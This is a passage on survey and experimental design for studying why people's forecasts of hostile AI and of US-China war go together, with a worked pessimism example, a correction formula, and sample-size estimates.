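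People who had read about the dangers of an arms race favoured cooperation over investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. Across the whole sample, support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other, and many people wanted both.

The experiment measured what people wanted their government to do, which can differ from what they expected to happen. Someone may support cooperation because they think war is likely without it. A survey that used support for cooperation to measure whether people expected it could therefore get the direction of the relationship wrong. The method is still useful because Zhang and Dafoe assigned the arguments at random, so they could tell whether reading one changed people's answers.

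### How pessimism alone creates a correlation

Suppose 1,000 forecasters answer two yes-or-no questions, whether AI will become hostile and whether the United States and China will go to war. Half are pessimists, who say yes to any question about a disaster with probability 0.6, and the other half say yes with probability 0.2. Each forecaster answers the two questions independently, and none has any belief about cooperation.

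| | Yes to both | Only hostile AI | Only war | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500 pessimists** | 180 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| **500 others** | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| **Everyone** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Half of the 400 people who expect hostile AI also expect war, compared with a third of the 600 who don't expect hostile AI. The correlation is the difference between those shares, 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17. Within each half of the sample, the correlation is zero, because a pessimist who expects hostile AI is no more likely to expect war than any other pessimist.

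A researcher who could identify the pessimists would see this immediately. In practice, researchers have to infer who is pessimistic from answers to other questions, such as whether there will be a severe financial crisis or a major volcanic eruption. One question isn't enough, because 40% of the pessimists will answer no and 20% of the others will answer yes.

If *r* is the correlation between any two answers, and the researcher allows for *k* unrelated questions of this kind, the correlation that remains is

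*r* / (1 + *kr*).

With *r* = 1/6, controlling for one extra question reduces the correlation only from 0.17 to 0.14. Controlling for five reduces it to 0.09, and for ten to 0.06. A study that included a single question about general optimism could easily report that the link between AI and war "survives controlling for pessimism" even if pessimism fully explained the link.

### A survey that could separate the explanations

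A better survey would ask for probabilities and give both forecasts the same deadline, say 2040. It would define AI hostility by what AI systems do, and ask separately how many people would die. That would distinguish people who expect a conflict from those who expect humanity to fare badly in one. Asking some people for percentages and others for odds would show how much the correlation depends on how they express small probabilities.

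It would also need separate questions about whether AIs will cooperate with humans and whether they will cooperate with each other, because the two beliefs can push forecasts of AI hostility in opposite directions.

Finally, people would give conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AI hostility if the United States and China go to war and the chance if they don't. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used a related method in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who came up with 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change their views on AI. Researchers could use the same kind of interview to find out what evidence about cooperation would matter to people.

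The main explanations would then predict different results:

| Why the forecasts go together | What the survey should find |
|---|---|
| **A shared belief about cooperation** | The correlation shrinks among people with the same beliefs about cooperation |
| **General pessimism** | Forecasts of unrelated disasters correlate with both about as strongly |
| **A belief that war makes AI more dangerous** | People give much higher forecasts of AI hostility if there is a war |
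| **A belief that the world is fragile** | Forecasts of mass death go together more than forecasts of conflict do |

More than one explanation could be true. The first pattern is also ambiguous, because general pessimism may lead people to doubt that intelligent agents cooperate. An experiment would help. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read evidence that intelligent agents cooperate, such as the University of Warwick results, and others to read evidence that they don't, such as the newer language models' defections in single-round games. Random assignment would make the groups about equally pessimistic at the start. If beliefs about cooperation affect both forecasts, the first group should then rate both AI hostility and war as less likely than the second group does.

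The study would have to be larger than the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, researchers need about 280 people, but for a correlation of 0.06 they need about 2,000. The experiment might need a similar number. If the reading made two groups' beliefs about cooperation differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief changed a forecast by 0.4 standard deviations, the forecasts would differ by only 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 1,100 people in each group.

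Reading about cooperation might lower people's forecasts of AI hostility and war simply by putting them in a better mood. To test this, another group should read something equally encouraging about an unrelated subject, such as progress against malaria. If their forecasts fall by just as much, the change has nothing to do with cooperation.
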